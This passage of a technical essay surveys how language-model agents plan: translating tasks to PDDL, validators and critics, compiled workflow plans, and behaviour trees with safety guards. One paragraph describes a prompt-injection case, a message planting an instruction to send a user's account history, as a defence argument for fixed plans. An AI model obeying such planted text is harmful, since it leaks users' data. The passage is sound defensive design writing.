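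Without the worked example, GPT-4 wrote a problem file that used a made-up predicate, `empty`, and left out the fact that one block was on the table. Code can catch the first error because `empty` isn't in the domain file, just as a schema check catches an invented operation. A file with only the second error would be well-formed but describe the wrong situation. With the example in the prompt, GPT-4 got this file right.

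The test covered seven domains with 20 tasks each. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest.

| Domain | GPT-4 plans by itself | GPT-4 translates, planner solves |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Rearranging stacks of blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
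| Building towers while climbing on them | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

GPT-4's own planning scores are out of date, but the combined system's failures are still useful to know about. Most came from faulty problem files. In the floor-painting tasks, for example, the model left out which tiles were connected, so the planner found no solution.

That failure is preferable because it leaves no plan to run. If the model mistranslates the goal, the planner may return a plan that is valid for the wrong goal, and the validator will accept it because it checks the plan against the same file. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. The models mistranslated between 4% and 8% of them. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*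 (2026) adds a loop of up to five rounds, in which a validator checks the form of the model's PDDL and a planner tests whether it has a solution. Such a loop can repair the floor-painting error, but it can't detect a solvable file that describes the wrong task.

Translation also has trouble with large problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on block-stacking problems, comparing planning directly with writing the problem file for a planner. At 30 blocks, no model they tested planned correctly in more than 20% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the problem file correctly in 100% of cases up to 100 blocks. This figure measures only translation, because the planner ran out of time on large problems and the researchers instead counted a file as a success if it matched the correct one.

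Their descriptions listed the blocks one fact at a time, which makes translation easy. People tend to write descriptions like "10,000 blocks, with the even-numbered ones in one stack", which expand into tens of thousands of lines of PDDL. On such problems the accuracy of direct translation fell by more than half in some domains, even for strong models. When Jiang and colleagues instead had the model write a short program to generate the PDDL file, their best models solved the problems at every size in the benchmark.

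### The model proposes and outside critics decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, object that translation is too small a role. A planner handles only problems that fit its language, while a model can suggest a plan for almost anything. In their design the model guesses and other programs, called critics, test the guess:

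1. The model writes a candidate plan.
2. Each critic examines it. Hard critics test correctness, for instance with VAL or a budget calculation. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
3. If all the hard critics accept, the plan goes to the user or to the executing software.
4. Otherwise a controller gathers the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The feedback can be a bare "no", one error, or a list of every error.

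People help write the critics' rules once per domain and clarify the request once per problem, but they take no part in the planning loop. Every plan the system outputs has passed the hard critics, so the system is as sound as those critics. Whether it finds a plan depends on which plans the model proposes.

In the experiments that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, feedback from VAL raised the success rate to 82% on block stacking within 15 rounds and to 70% on a logistics domain. On a version of block stacking with misleading names, the rate reached only about 10%, because the model rarely guessed anything close to a solution. In a travel-planning test, critics raised the success rate about sixfold, but the best earlier method had succeeded only 0.7% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

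Small models still gain a lot from having code check their plans. *GAVEL* (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on long household-style tasks. By themselves, they succeeded on 21.8% and 41.2% of tasks. When code returned each invalid plan to the model along with the failure, they succeeded on 55.4% and 76.4%, using about three model calls per task. GAVEL's own method uses code to fix errors whose repair follows from the rules of the actions, such as a missing "open the fridge" step, and sends the model only the errors that need judgement. This cut the smaller model's planning time from 27.6 seconds to 15.0.

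A critic needs information that the model doesn't have. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tried a critic that was a second call to the same model, with the same history. Impossible actions ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks with this critic and 67% without it. Agents with the critic also ran out of steps more often, in 15% of runs compared with 0.6%, because each rejected proposal used up a step.

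### The model writes a whole plan and an engine runs it

The same study compared having a model write a complete plan before acting with having it act step by step, able to check the current state at any time. An impossible action counted as failure in both arrangements. The study used 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable, and four older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a cheaper version of each).

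Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that every model did worse when acting step by step than when writing the full plan first, with the best result falling from 77.5% of the solvable tasks to 40%. They also proved that, in their set-up, acting step by step should never be worse, since the agent could write the full plan and then carry it out. Agents looked at the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the prompt advised them to look when unsure. They mostly committed to one action at a time based on beliefs they never tested. Models trained for long reasoning may behave differently.

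Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, puts a barrier between the two stages. The system handles data-processing jobs such as "read this file, keep the salaries above 40,000, store them in a database and export the result". A library holds 25 ready-made operations, each with a fixed type of input and output. The model, GPT-4o-mini, chooses operations from the library, fills in their parameters and says which feeds into which. Ordinary code then makes seven checks:

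- every operation exists in the library
- every connection joins two operations in the plan
- the output type of each operation fits the input of the next
- the connections form no loop
- no operation stands unconnected
- every operation after the first has exactly one input
- every required parameter is present

If the plan passes, a compiler joins the library's prewritten code into a program and runs it. The model takes no further part and cannot try again.

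Harikumar compared PlanCompiler with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote ordinary Python programs for the same 300 tasks. A task counted as solved only if all three runs succeeded. PlanCompiler solved 278 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 202 and Claude solved 187. Their model calls cost $0.36, $2.14 and $18.39 respectively.

The comparison used different models, which explains part of the price gap, although it is to the design's credit that a cheap model was enough. The baselines wrote each program in a single attempt without running it, unlike today's coding agents, so the result does not show that a fixed plan beats a step-by-step agent. The tasks also match the library. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from calling a column `total` or `frequency` where the benchmark required `count`, the name the library's counting operation always uses. Without those failures GPT-4.1 would have solved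 about 246 tasks, still fewer than PlanCompiler. On the 50 tasks built around databases, Claude solved 45 and PlanCompiler solved 42.

PlanCompiler's validator caught nine of its 22 failures, rejecting plans that confused a database connection with a file or a table, so those failures did no harm. The other 13 plans passed every check, ran without an error and gave the wrong output. In each, the model had avoided the counting operation and written the count into a database query, which the library accepts as free text. That single free-text field let the model bypass the structured operations, as `run_command` does in a list of narrow tools.

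*Compiled AI* (2026) takes the separation further for business processes that run thousands of times a day. In its design, the model writes the workflow once, engineers test it like any other software, and only steps that need judgement call a model at run time, within fixed bounds.

Fixing the plan early is also a general defence against prompt injection. If the plan exists before the agent reads any untrusted text, a planted instruction can't add a step. Suppose the plan for the bill errand is to read the friend's message, halve the total and pay that friend. An instruction in the message to "also send the account history to this address" has no effect, because the plan sends only the payment. The total in the message can still be false, so the amount needs its own check. A fixed plan also prevents the agent from changing course for a legitimate reason, such as a message saying that another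 friend has already paid.

### Correct according to the description

VAL checks a plan against a description of the world, and both VAL and planners rely entirely on that description. Kambhampati and colleagues accurately describe an accepted plan as guaranteed correct "by its model", meaning the model of the actions.

The PDDL above contains a mistake of this kind. It lets the robot open the fridge with a full hand, because `open` does not require `hand-empty`. If the user wants the robot to carry a jar from the pantry to the fridge, a planner could have it pick up the jar, walk over and open the door, and VAL would accept each step. But a robot with one gripper would be unable to open the door while holding the jar. A second planner or validator wouldn't catch the mistake if it read the same file.

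A file that is too strict is less dangerous than one that is too permissive, but it can rule out workable plans. If the file required an empty hand for walking, the planner would find no way to carry anything from one place to another. The file can also omit side effects. If opening the fridge sets off an alarm after two minutes and the file doesn't mention it, no plan will take the alarm into account.

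So who writes the domain file matters a great deal. LLM+P assumes a human expert writes it. Kambhampati and colleagues let a model draft the actions and have a person correct them once per domain, which is much less work than checking every plan. Still, a draft can look right but be too loose, as the one-way cancellation rule for airline bookings was. Writing the file is harder for robots that meet new objects every day. *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach*, by Merz Hoffmeister, Scassellati and Rakita, gives the reliance on hand-built descriptions as a reason to avoid classical planners in such settings.

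A harness can limit the damage from errors in the description by checking each precondition against the gripper's sensor or the bank's records just before the step runs. The description then only has to list the right preconditions, because the sensor or records show whether they hold.

### When the model plans well by itself

Kambhampati and colleagues could cite a study in which only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. Later models have done better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, since extended to newer models, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models and classical planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed plans of more than a thousand steps. The language models had no tools and one attempt at each task, and VAL checked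 every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. The researchers also replaced every name with a random string, which removes any hint from the words but makes no difference to a classical planner.

| | Tasks solved | With names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
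| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals don't show that Gemini and Scorpion Maidu were strong in different domains. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about serving sandwiches, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, against 31. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised the scrambled versions of four well-known domains, so training may have helped there. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks when they were scrambled.

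Finding the shortest plan is a separate skill. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, report that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for towers of more than 100 blocks, while classical planners with a 60-second limit gave out at about 25. The blocks in these problems do not get in each other's way, so the shortest length has a formula. For $k$ target blocks, with $d(b)$ other blocks on top of target $b$,

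$$C = \sum_b 2\,d(b) + 2(k-1)$$

since clearing a block away takes two actions and so does placing one. A simple procedure solves every such problem, and a general planner has to discover that by search. Overall, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems and only 21% by a shortest plan. With two target blocks in each tower, which do interfere, the 21% fell to 10%.

The newest models make fewer errors. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) gave seven models 320 boards whose shortest solutions take 10 to 40 moves. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 all scored 100% on execution and coordination without tools. When asked for the shortest plan, they used an average of 8.3, 9.7 and 13.0 moves too many, respectively. Scores are lower on messier work. In *MobilePA-Bench* (2026), which has agents plan tasks on a phone, GPT-6 Astra led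 with 76.9% and nine of 14 models scored below 70%. That benchmark also tests tool use, memory and the management of sub-agents, so its scores are weak evidence about planning alone.

If a model can plan this well, there is less reason to use an outside planner than there was in 2024, but almost as much reason to use an outside validator. A planner that fails returns no plan, while a model that fails may return an invalid plan that looks plausible. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a model that fails on 0.9% of boards would still solve 320 in a row about one time in twenty. A validator checks each plan directly and needs no search. Checking a strong model's plans with VAL therefore gives the same assurance against invalid plans as using a classical planner, as long as the PDDL is correct.

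A planner can show that no plan exists, by exhausting the possibilities, whereas a validator can only reject the plans it receives. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that their four models recognised an unsolvable task in 32 of 360 attempts and usually tried something impossible instead. These models are old, and the 2026 scores above come from solvable tasks, so it is unclear how far the weakness persists. A planner can also guarantee the shortest plan if it has enough time.

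A planner also needs fewer computing resources if the problem is small enough. Corrêa and colleagues ran theirs on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, often for seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. For a robot that plans the same kind of errand a hundred times a day, that difference may be reason enough to use a planner, even if the model never makes a mistake.

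Finally, an explicit plan leaves a record. The domain file, problem file, plan and validator's result show the system's assumptions and intended actions, and anyone can rerun the check later. The plan can come from a language model or a planner. Having the record does not guarantee that people who read it will catch the mistakes.

### Plans that depend on what the agent finds

The PDDL version of the errand assumed that the bread was in the fridge. The actual instruction was to search the pantry, then the fridge, and pick up the bread if the robot found it. No fixed sequence of actions can do that, because the third step depends on what the robot sees in the second. PlanCompiler can't express the errand because its plans have no branches and can use each operation only once, while the errand requires searching two places.

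One solution is a plan with branches:

```
go to pantry, look inside
  bread there:  pick it up, done
  no bread:     go to fridge, open it, look inside
                  bread there:  pick it up, done
                  no bread:     report that there is none
```

A validator now has to simulate every branch, and the goal has to allow for the last one, where the robot finds nothing and reports this. This plan has three endings, but a plan whose later steps depend on every earlier observation can have $2^k$ endings after $k$ yes-or-no observations, so writing out all the branches becomes impractical as $k$ grows.

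The other solution is to plan again after each observation. The robot goes to the pantry, the harness records "no bread here" as a fact, and the planner starts from the new state. Each plan is short and has no branches. But the planner can send the robot to the fridge first unless the description forbids it, for example by making "the pantry has been searched" a precondition of opening the fridge. Replanning also needs code that decides when the current plan no longer makes sense, for instance when someone takes the loaf while the robot is crossing the kitchen. Game developers and roboticists often write this kind of decision into a behaviour tree, which tests its conditions repeatedly while the task runs.

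## How a behaviour tree works

A program called the engine runs a behaviour tree by repeatedly sending a signal, called a tick, to the top node, or root. The tick passes down the branches, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or running to the node above. Computer game programmers developed behaviour trees in the 2000s to control characters with many skills, and roboticists adopted them from about 2012. According to *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022), games came first because walking and grasping are trivial in a virtual world, so game programmers had large sets of skills to combine sooner.

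### The parts of a tree

The ends of the branches, or leaves, are conditions and actions. A condition tests a fact, such as whether the fridge is open, and returns success or failure at once. An action does something that may take a while, so it returns running until it has finished, and then success or failure. Every other node has children and a rule for passing the tick on to them:

| Node | Where the tick goes | Success | Failure |
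|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | To each child in order, stopping at the first that does not succeed | All children succeed | One child fails |
| Fallback | To each child in order, stopping at the first that does not fail | One child succeeds | All children fail |
| Parallel | To all $N$ children | At least $M$ succeed | More than $N-M$ fail |
| Decorator | To its single child, or nowhere | Depends on its rule | Depends on its rule |

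In the remaining cases, a sequence, fallback or parallel node returns running. The designer chooses $M$. A decorator can, for example, swap its child's success and failure, stop the child after ten seconds, or no longer tick it after three failures.

Parent and child nodes exchange only ticks and these three statuses. Nodes share other information by writing it to the blackboard, which *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (Kelley, 2024) describes as a store of named values that every node can read and change.

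### The bread errand, tick by tick

The tree below carries out the bread errand, searching the pantry before the fridge. Question marks show conditions and capitals show actions. `NOT` is a decorator that swaps success and failure.

```
Fallback: get bread
  holding bread?
  Sequence: try the pantry
    NOT pantry ruled out?
    Fallback: be at the pantry
      at pantry?
      GO TO pantry
    LOOK in pantry
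    PICK UP bread
  Sequence: try the fridge
    pantry ruled out?
    Fallback: be at the fridge
      at fridge?
      GO TO fridge
    Fallback: have the fridge open
      fridge open?
      OPEN fridge
    LOOK in fridge
    PICK UP bread
```

If either `LOOK` action finds no bread, it writes "pantry ruled out" or "fridge ruled out" to the blackboard and returns failure. Suppose that each walk takes three ticks and opening the fridge takes one. The pantry is empty in both of these worlds:

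| Tick | What the nodes find | Action that runs | Root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No bread in hand, pantry not ruled out, robot not at the pantry | `GO TO pantry` | Running |
| 4 | `LOOK` finds no bread, so the pantry sequence fails and the tick moves on to the fridge sequence | `GO TO fridge` | Running |
| 5–6 | Pantry ruled out, robot not yet at the fridge | `GO TO fridge` | Running |
| 7 | Robot at the fridge, door closed | `OPEN fridge` | Running |
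| 8, bread in fridge | Door open, `LOOK` finds bread | `PICK UP bread` | Running |
| 9, bread in fridge | Bread in hand | None | Success |
| 8, no bread | Door open, `LOOK` finds no bread | None | Failure |

The robot ends the errand with bread in the gripper or with a failure that the harness can pass on to the user. The harness should not report every failure as "there is no bread", because the root also returns failure if a chair blocks the way to the pantry. The harness can distinguish the cases by checking whether the blackboard shows that both places have been ruled out.

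The blocked pantry is also why the fridge sequence starts with a condition. A fallback moves on after any kind of failure, so without that condition, a robot that could not reach the pantry would search the fridge, against the instruction.

### When something changes midway

Suppose the fridge door swings shut just after tick 8, while the robot is reaching for the bread. At tick 9 the condition `fridge open?` fails, so the tick goes to `OPEN fridge` instead of `PICK UP bread`. The engine stops the reaching movement because `PICK UP bread` no longer receives ticks. At tick 10 the door is open again and the robot goes back to picking up the bread.

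The tree checks the door on every tick, so it treats a door that has closed by itself like one that was closed from the start, and the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule. A fixed plan of "go, open, pick up" would have continued with the third step. The tree's ability to respond to changes, which roboticists call reactivity, also helps when a change is favourable. If someone hands the robot a loaf on its way to the fridge, `holding bread?` succeeds at the next tick and the robot stops walking.

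Reactivity has drawbacks. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) point out in their textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* that checking all the conditions can take a lot of resources or even be infeasible. For a software agent, each check may be a query to someone else's server. The engine also needs actions that it can interrupt. A robot arm can stop halfway, but once the harness has sent a bank transfer, it will go through even if its node never gets another tick.

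Repeated ticks can also repeat an action. Suppose a sequence contains `TRANSFER $42` and then `SEND receipt`. While the receipt is on its way, each new tick starts at the transfer again and may pay the friend a second time. Colledanchise and Ögren discuss a milder case, an `Unlock Door` action that meets a door already unlocked and might either succeed at once or fail because the key won't turn. They recommend pairing the action with a condition that tests its result:

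```
Fallback: bill paid
  bill paid?
  TRANSFER $42
```

Here the tree runs the payment only when the payment's postcondition is false, so that condition has to read a record that changes as soon as the harness sends the transfer. If it reads a bank statement that lags by a minute, the tree may pay again at every tick until the statement shows the transfer.

### What a tree remembers

A sequence with memory skips children that have already succeeded, until the whole sequence succeeds or fails. If the fridge sequence had memory, tick 9 would go straight to `PICK UP bread` with the door closed. The arm would hit the door or the action would fail, which would fail the sequence and clear its memory. Only the next tick would open the door. Colledanchise and Ögren therefore advise using memory only where no unexpected event can undo a finished step, as on a production line where a robot moves parts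 within a fixed workspace.

Memory would not fully solve the payment problem either. It prevents a second transfer while the receipt is on its way, but it clears when the sequence succeeds, so the next tick would trigger another payment.

The bread tree stores one fact on the blackboard, that the pantry is ruled out, and it needs this fact to complete the errand. When the robot is halfway between the pantry and the fridge, its sensors may show the same scene before and after it searches the pantry, but it should walk to the pantry before the search and to the fridge afterwards. A tree without memory selects the same action whenever its conditions have the same values.

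The note on the blackboard has two drawbacks. If someone puts a loaf in the pantry after the robot has looked there, the robot will not find it. The note also connects two branches that look independent. If a developer deletes the pantry branch, nothing writes the note and the fridge branch can never start. Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, discourage blackboard variables because they break the tree's modularity in this way.

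### The formal version

Colledanchise and Ögren define a tree mathematically, which makes it possible to prove things about it. Let $x_k$ be the state of the world at step $k$, including the blackboard if there is one. A subtree $i$ is a triple

$$\mathcal{T}_i = \{f_i,\ r_i,\ \Delta t\}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. If the subtree is in control, the next state is $x_{k+1} = f_i(x_k)$. The function $r_i$ gives the subtree's status in each state, and so divides the states into a success region $S_i$, a failure region $F_i$ and a running region $R_i$.

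A sequence of two subtrees is a new subtree with index 0:

$$(f_0, r_0)(x) = \begin{cases} (f_2, r_2)(x) & \text{if } x \in S_1 \\ (f_1, r_1)(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The rule for a fallback is the same except that it tests $x \in F_1$. Applying the rules repeatedly builds longer sequences and fallbacks. The result is always a subtree of the same form, so a designer can replace a single action with a large tree, or the reverse, without changing anything above it.

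Take $\mathcal{T}_1$ as the part of the bread tree that keeps the fridge open and $\mathcal{T}_2$ as `PICK UP bread`. The region $S_1$ contains the states in which the door is open. When the door closes, $x$ leaves $S_1$, and the formula hands control back to $\mathcal{T}_1$. The regions combine in the same way. For a sequence, Ögren and Sprague derive

$$S_0 = S_1 \cap S_2, \qquad F_0 = F_1 \cup (S_1 \cap F_2)$$

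Their definition separates the control signal a subtree selects, $u_i(x)$, from the function that describes how the world responds to it. Any proof about a tree is only as reliable as that function, just as a plan validator's result is only as reliable as its description of the actions.

### Whether the tree reaches its goal

Ögren and Sprague prove a condition under which a tree is sure to succeed. Each leaf controls the robot in some region of states. Suppose the leaves can be numbered so that the state only moves from one region to a later one or to success, and never stays in a region longer than a time $\tau$. Then a tree with $N$ such regions succeeds within $N\tau$.

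A tree can break this condition even though each of its actions makes sense. Backchaining, one way to build trees automatically, starts from the goal and uses action descriptions much like those in PDDL. It replaces the goal condition with a fallback that tests the condition and, if it is false, checks the preconditions of an action that achieves it and then runs that action. It then replaces each precondition in the same way.

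Iovino and colleagues show that a robot can get stuck in a loop if its tree checks preconditions in the wrong order. Suppose the robot has to place a cube at a delivery station, which requires being at the station and holding the cube. If the tree checks the station first, the robot drives there and then leaves to fetch the cube. Once it leaves, the station check fails on the next tick and the tree sends it back. This repeats indefinitely unless something limits the number of ticks. Checks on single calls would not catch the loop. Putting the preconditions in the order in which a plan achieves them prevents it.

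### A guard that keeps the rest safe

The textbook also proves that a suitable guard subtree, placed first in a sequence, can keep everything after it out of danger. Let $O$ be the states to avoid, such as an empty battery. The guard needs three properties:

- From any state in a region $I$, it never lets the system enter $O$.
- From any state in $I$, it reaches its own success region $S_1$ within a bounded time.
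- Every reachable state that lies outside $S_1$ but within a distance $d$ of it belongs to $I$.

The second subtree can do anything at all, provided that no single step of it moves the state by $d$ or more:

$$\max_x \lVert x - f_2(x) \rVert < d$$

Under these conditions, if the system starts in $I$, it never enters $O$. The second subtree runs only while the state is in $S_1$. Any step that takes the state out of $S_1$ moves it less than $d$, so it ends up in $I$, where the guard takes over.

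In the textbook's example, a robot moves up to 100 units away from its charger, and driving back uses 0.1% of the battery per unit. The guard lets the main task run while the battery is above 20%. Otherwise the robot drives back and charges until the battery is full, because if it stopped charging at 21%, it would have to return soon after leaving. The region $I$ contains the states with at least 15% left, and $d$ is 5. One step of the main task can't take the battery from above 20% to below 15%, and a robot with 15% left can reach the charger from the farthest point with 5% to spare.

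Both limits matter. If a single step could use 15% of the battery, the charge might drop from 21% to 6% at the farthest point, leaving the robot unable to get back. The same could happen if the robot could travel much farther than 100 units.

### Deletion has no small step

Some software actions fit this result well. Suppose a guard lets the payment agent's other branches run only while the account holds at least $500, and the payment operation accepts at most $100. One step can't take the balance below $400, and the guard stops all spending by the tree once the balance is under $500. This guard never refills the account, so it lacks the second property, but the account is still safe because doing nothing is enough to avoid $O$. The argument assumes that only the tree draws on the account, since a standing order could empty it even after the guard had stopped the tree's spending.

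The result does not carry over to actions such as deleting a database table. The guard can check that the table exists and that the disk has space, and return success, yet the table can be gone by the next tick. There is no state between "intact" and "deleted" in which the guard could take over, so no measure of distance gives a useful margin $d$.

The proof can do without distance, however. It only needs every step that the second subtree takes from $S_1$ to end in $S_1$ or $I$:

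$$f_2(x) \in S_1 \cup I \quad \text{for every } x \in S_1$$

The bound on step size guarantees this for any second subtree. Where steps can be large, a developer has to establish it separately for each operation the subtree can run, and there are at least two ways to do so. One is to put a condition directly before the deletion that tests this particular call, such as whether the user approved deleting this table. That is an ordinary plausibility check, and it may miss cases. The other is to offer only an operation that moves the table to a recycle bin for 30 days, so that a person can recover it after a wrong step. This works only if the agent cannot empty the bin.

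The guard also has to run between any two steps of the main task. If one leaf runs a script that makes a hundred calls, the guard doesn't check again until all of them have finished, and their combined effect counts as a single step in the theorem.

### State machines, decision trees, scripts and workflow graphs

Several other structures determine what an agent does next. A finite state machine consists of states, each with an action, and arrows that show which event leads from one state to another. A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no questions with an action at the end of each branch. A workflow graph, as in PlanCompiler, connects steps with arrows that carry control or data from one to the next.

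| Structure | What selects the next step | Response to an unexpected change | Memory of earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree | Conditions and statuses, checked from the root at every tick | Built in, for whatever the conditions test | Only through memory nodes or the blackboard |
| State machine | The arrows out of the current state | Only where the designer drew an arrow | The current state |
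| Decision tree | The questions, from the top each time | Built in, if the program keeps asking | None |
| Plain script | The next line | Only where the programmer wrote a test | Variables and the current line |
| Workflow graph | The arrows out of the finished step | Only where the graph has a branch | The current step and stored results |

Behaviour trees are most similar to decision trees. Colledanchise and Ögren show that a behaviour tree can reproduce any decision tree by using actions that always return "running". But a decision tree's actions return no information, which makes it hard to respond when one fails.

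Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, compared which structures can reproduce each other's behaviour, given the same actions and conditions. Behaviour trees without memory can do exactly what decision trees can. Memory nodes add some power, but there is a state machine with only three actions that no tree with memory nodes can reproduce. Trees that can also read and write variables are as powerful as state machines. The general method for converting a state machine into such a tree stores the current state in a variable and gives each state its own branch. The order of the branches then no longer matters, and Biggar and colleagues consider the original state machine easier to read.

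The choice between a tree and a state machine depends mostly on which is easier to build and change. In a state machine, each state has to specify where to go next, so $N$ states can have up to about $N^2$ arrows between them. Colledanchise and Ögren compare these arrows to the "go to" statement of early programming languages, which jumps to another place in the program without returning. A tick in a behaviour tree is more like a function call, because control returns to the parent, so a node doesn't need to know what runs after it.

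Iovino and colleagues measured the difference by counting the nodes and connections a developer has to add or remove for a given change. They began this work in *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees* (2022). The basic task was to fetch one cube. They also counted changes to a hierarchical state machine, in which states can contain other states, built to behave exactly like the tree.

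| Change | Behaviour tree | State machine | Hierarchical state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuck in the arm after grasping | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Try a slower, safer route if the normal one fails | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Dock at the end | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Recharge whenever the battery is low | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| The same recharging, added to a five-cube task | 6 | 26 | Not counted |

On the small task, neither the tree nor the plain state machine consistently needs fewer edits. The tree has a clear advantage in the last row, where the state machine needs a new arrow from every existing state to the recharging state. Adding a step in the middle of a large state machine would still take only about five edits, so the result favours trees mainly for interruptions that can happen at any point, such as a low battery or an emergency stop.

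The counts also only approximate programming effort, since the researchers did not time any programmers. The five-cube tree started with more nodes and connections than the state machine, 153 compared with 114. The robot behaved much the same under both designs, in simulation and in a laboratory test. Iovino and colleagues conclude that state machines are probably easier for short tasks in controlled surroundings, and that trees are better when someone will later modify or reuse the design.

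Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning*, argue for state machines over behaviour trees. A state machine can wait for an event instead of ticking constantly, and their system loads parts of a plan only when it needs them. They have not yet measured how much computing this saves. When three GPT models wrote navigation plans in both forms, about 90% of the state-machine plans were fully correct, against 54% of the trees. The gap came entirely from prompts without an example. When the prompt included one, all 150 trees and 145 of 149 state machines were correct.

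## Language models inside a fixed behaviour tree

The bread tree needs no language model, because sensors can answer its conditions and its actions are fixed. The bill errand does need one, since the total is in a friend's message. A developer can write the tree by hand and give the model a single leaf:

```
Sequence: settle the bill
  Fallback: total known
    total known?
    FIND total in message      (language model)
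  HALVE total
  Fallback: payment allowed
    within limit or approved?
    ASK user
  Fallback: bill paid
    bill paid?
    TRANSFER half to friend
```

The model returns a number, ordinary code writes it to the blackboard, and the rest of the tree runs without the model. The model can still misread the total, but it can't skip the approval or pay twice. The tree checks `total known?` because the engine keeps ticking while it waits for the user. Without this check, every tick would call the model again, and the model might return a different total after the user had approved the first.

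### Early versions

In 2024, Kelley proposed running language models inside behaviour trees and built Dendron, a Python library for writing such agents. The tree is meant to combine language models with classical AI and ordinary code. Kelley used Dendron to build a chat agent, an agent that inspects infrastructure through a camera on a robot or vehicle, and an agent that follows safety constraints its model did not learn in training. The third is the most relevant here because a developer can change a constraint in the tree without retraining the model. The case studies show that such agents can be built, but not how much the tree helps, because Kelley did not compare any agent with and without its tree.

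In *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a team tried using a language model as a condition leaf. People writing behaviours could supply a prompt and a text pattern, and the leaf succeeded if the model's reply matched the pattern. The team tested a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 by having it count to four. The format of its replies varied, and the leaf made no meaningful difference to what the robots could do. The team moved on to larger online models but reports no results for them.

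### A different menu at each stage

Wake and Wagle (2026), in *SharedKV-BT*, replace the free-text reply with a choice from a list, and the list depends on where the tree is. In their main test, a simulated robot arm puts milk, bread, cereal and a can of Coke into the right bins. For each object the tree goes through three stages:

| Stage | Skills the model can choose |
|---|---|
| Acquire | `DIRECT_GRASP`, `ORIENTED_GRASP`, `RESET_AND_RETRY` |
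| Transport | `MOVE_TO_BIN` |
| Deposit | `ALIGN_AND_PLACE` |

The model also fills in arguments, such as which object to grasp. One decision works like this:

1. The active node supplies the fields to fill and the candidates for each field.
2. The model reads the instruction and a text description of the current state once. The program keeps the results of that reading in memory (the KV cache) and reuses them for every candidate.
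3. The program scores all the candidates in parallel and takes the best one in each field.
4. Separate software carries out the chosen action.
5. Code outside the model tests the stage's postcondition. If it holds, the tree moves on, and otherwise it tries again up to a limit.

A candidate label $c$ made of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ gets the average log probability of those tokens as its score:

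$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\,\log \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(w_j \mid q, w_{<j})$$

Here $q$ is everything the model reads before the label, including the prompt for the field. Suppose one label is a single token with probability 0.5 and another is two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9. A decoder that picks the most likely token at each step takes the first label. The average is higher for the second, at $\log 0.6$ against $\log 0.5$, although its total probability is only 0.36. Averaging avoids penalising labels for their length, but it also raises the scores of labels whose endings are easy to predict.

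Like constrained decoding, scoring needs access to the model's probabilities and cache. A developer using a proprietary model could still change the list of tools at each stage.

Because the program picks each field separately, it can combine a skill with an argument that doesn't suit it. Wake and Wagle designed their menus so that every combination could run. Other applications would need a separate check.

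### What the shorter menu changed

Wake and Wagle compared the stage-limited menu with one that always listed all five skills, four objects and four destinations. Both conditions used the same tree, physical skills and number of retries. They also tested the stage-limited menu with ordinary token-by-token constrained decoding. The model was Qwen2.5-3B, which has three billion parameters.

| | Stage's choices, whole labels scored | All choices, whole labels scored | Stage's choices, token by token |
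|---|---|---|---|
| Correct skill and object | 113 of 120 | 90 of 120 | 68 of 120 |
| Episodes completed | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Time per decision | 128 ms | 316 ms | 625 ms |

The gap in completed episodes arose because the model, when given the full menu, picked up an object and then chose to grasp again at the transport stage. The harness rejected all 90 of these choices. The stage-limited menu prevented this mistake because the tree allowed only one skill at the transport stage.

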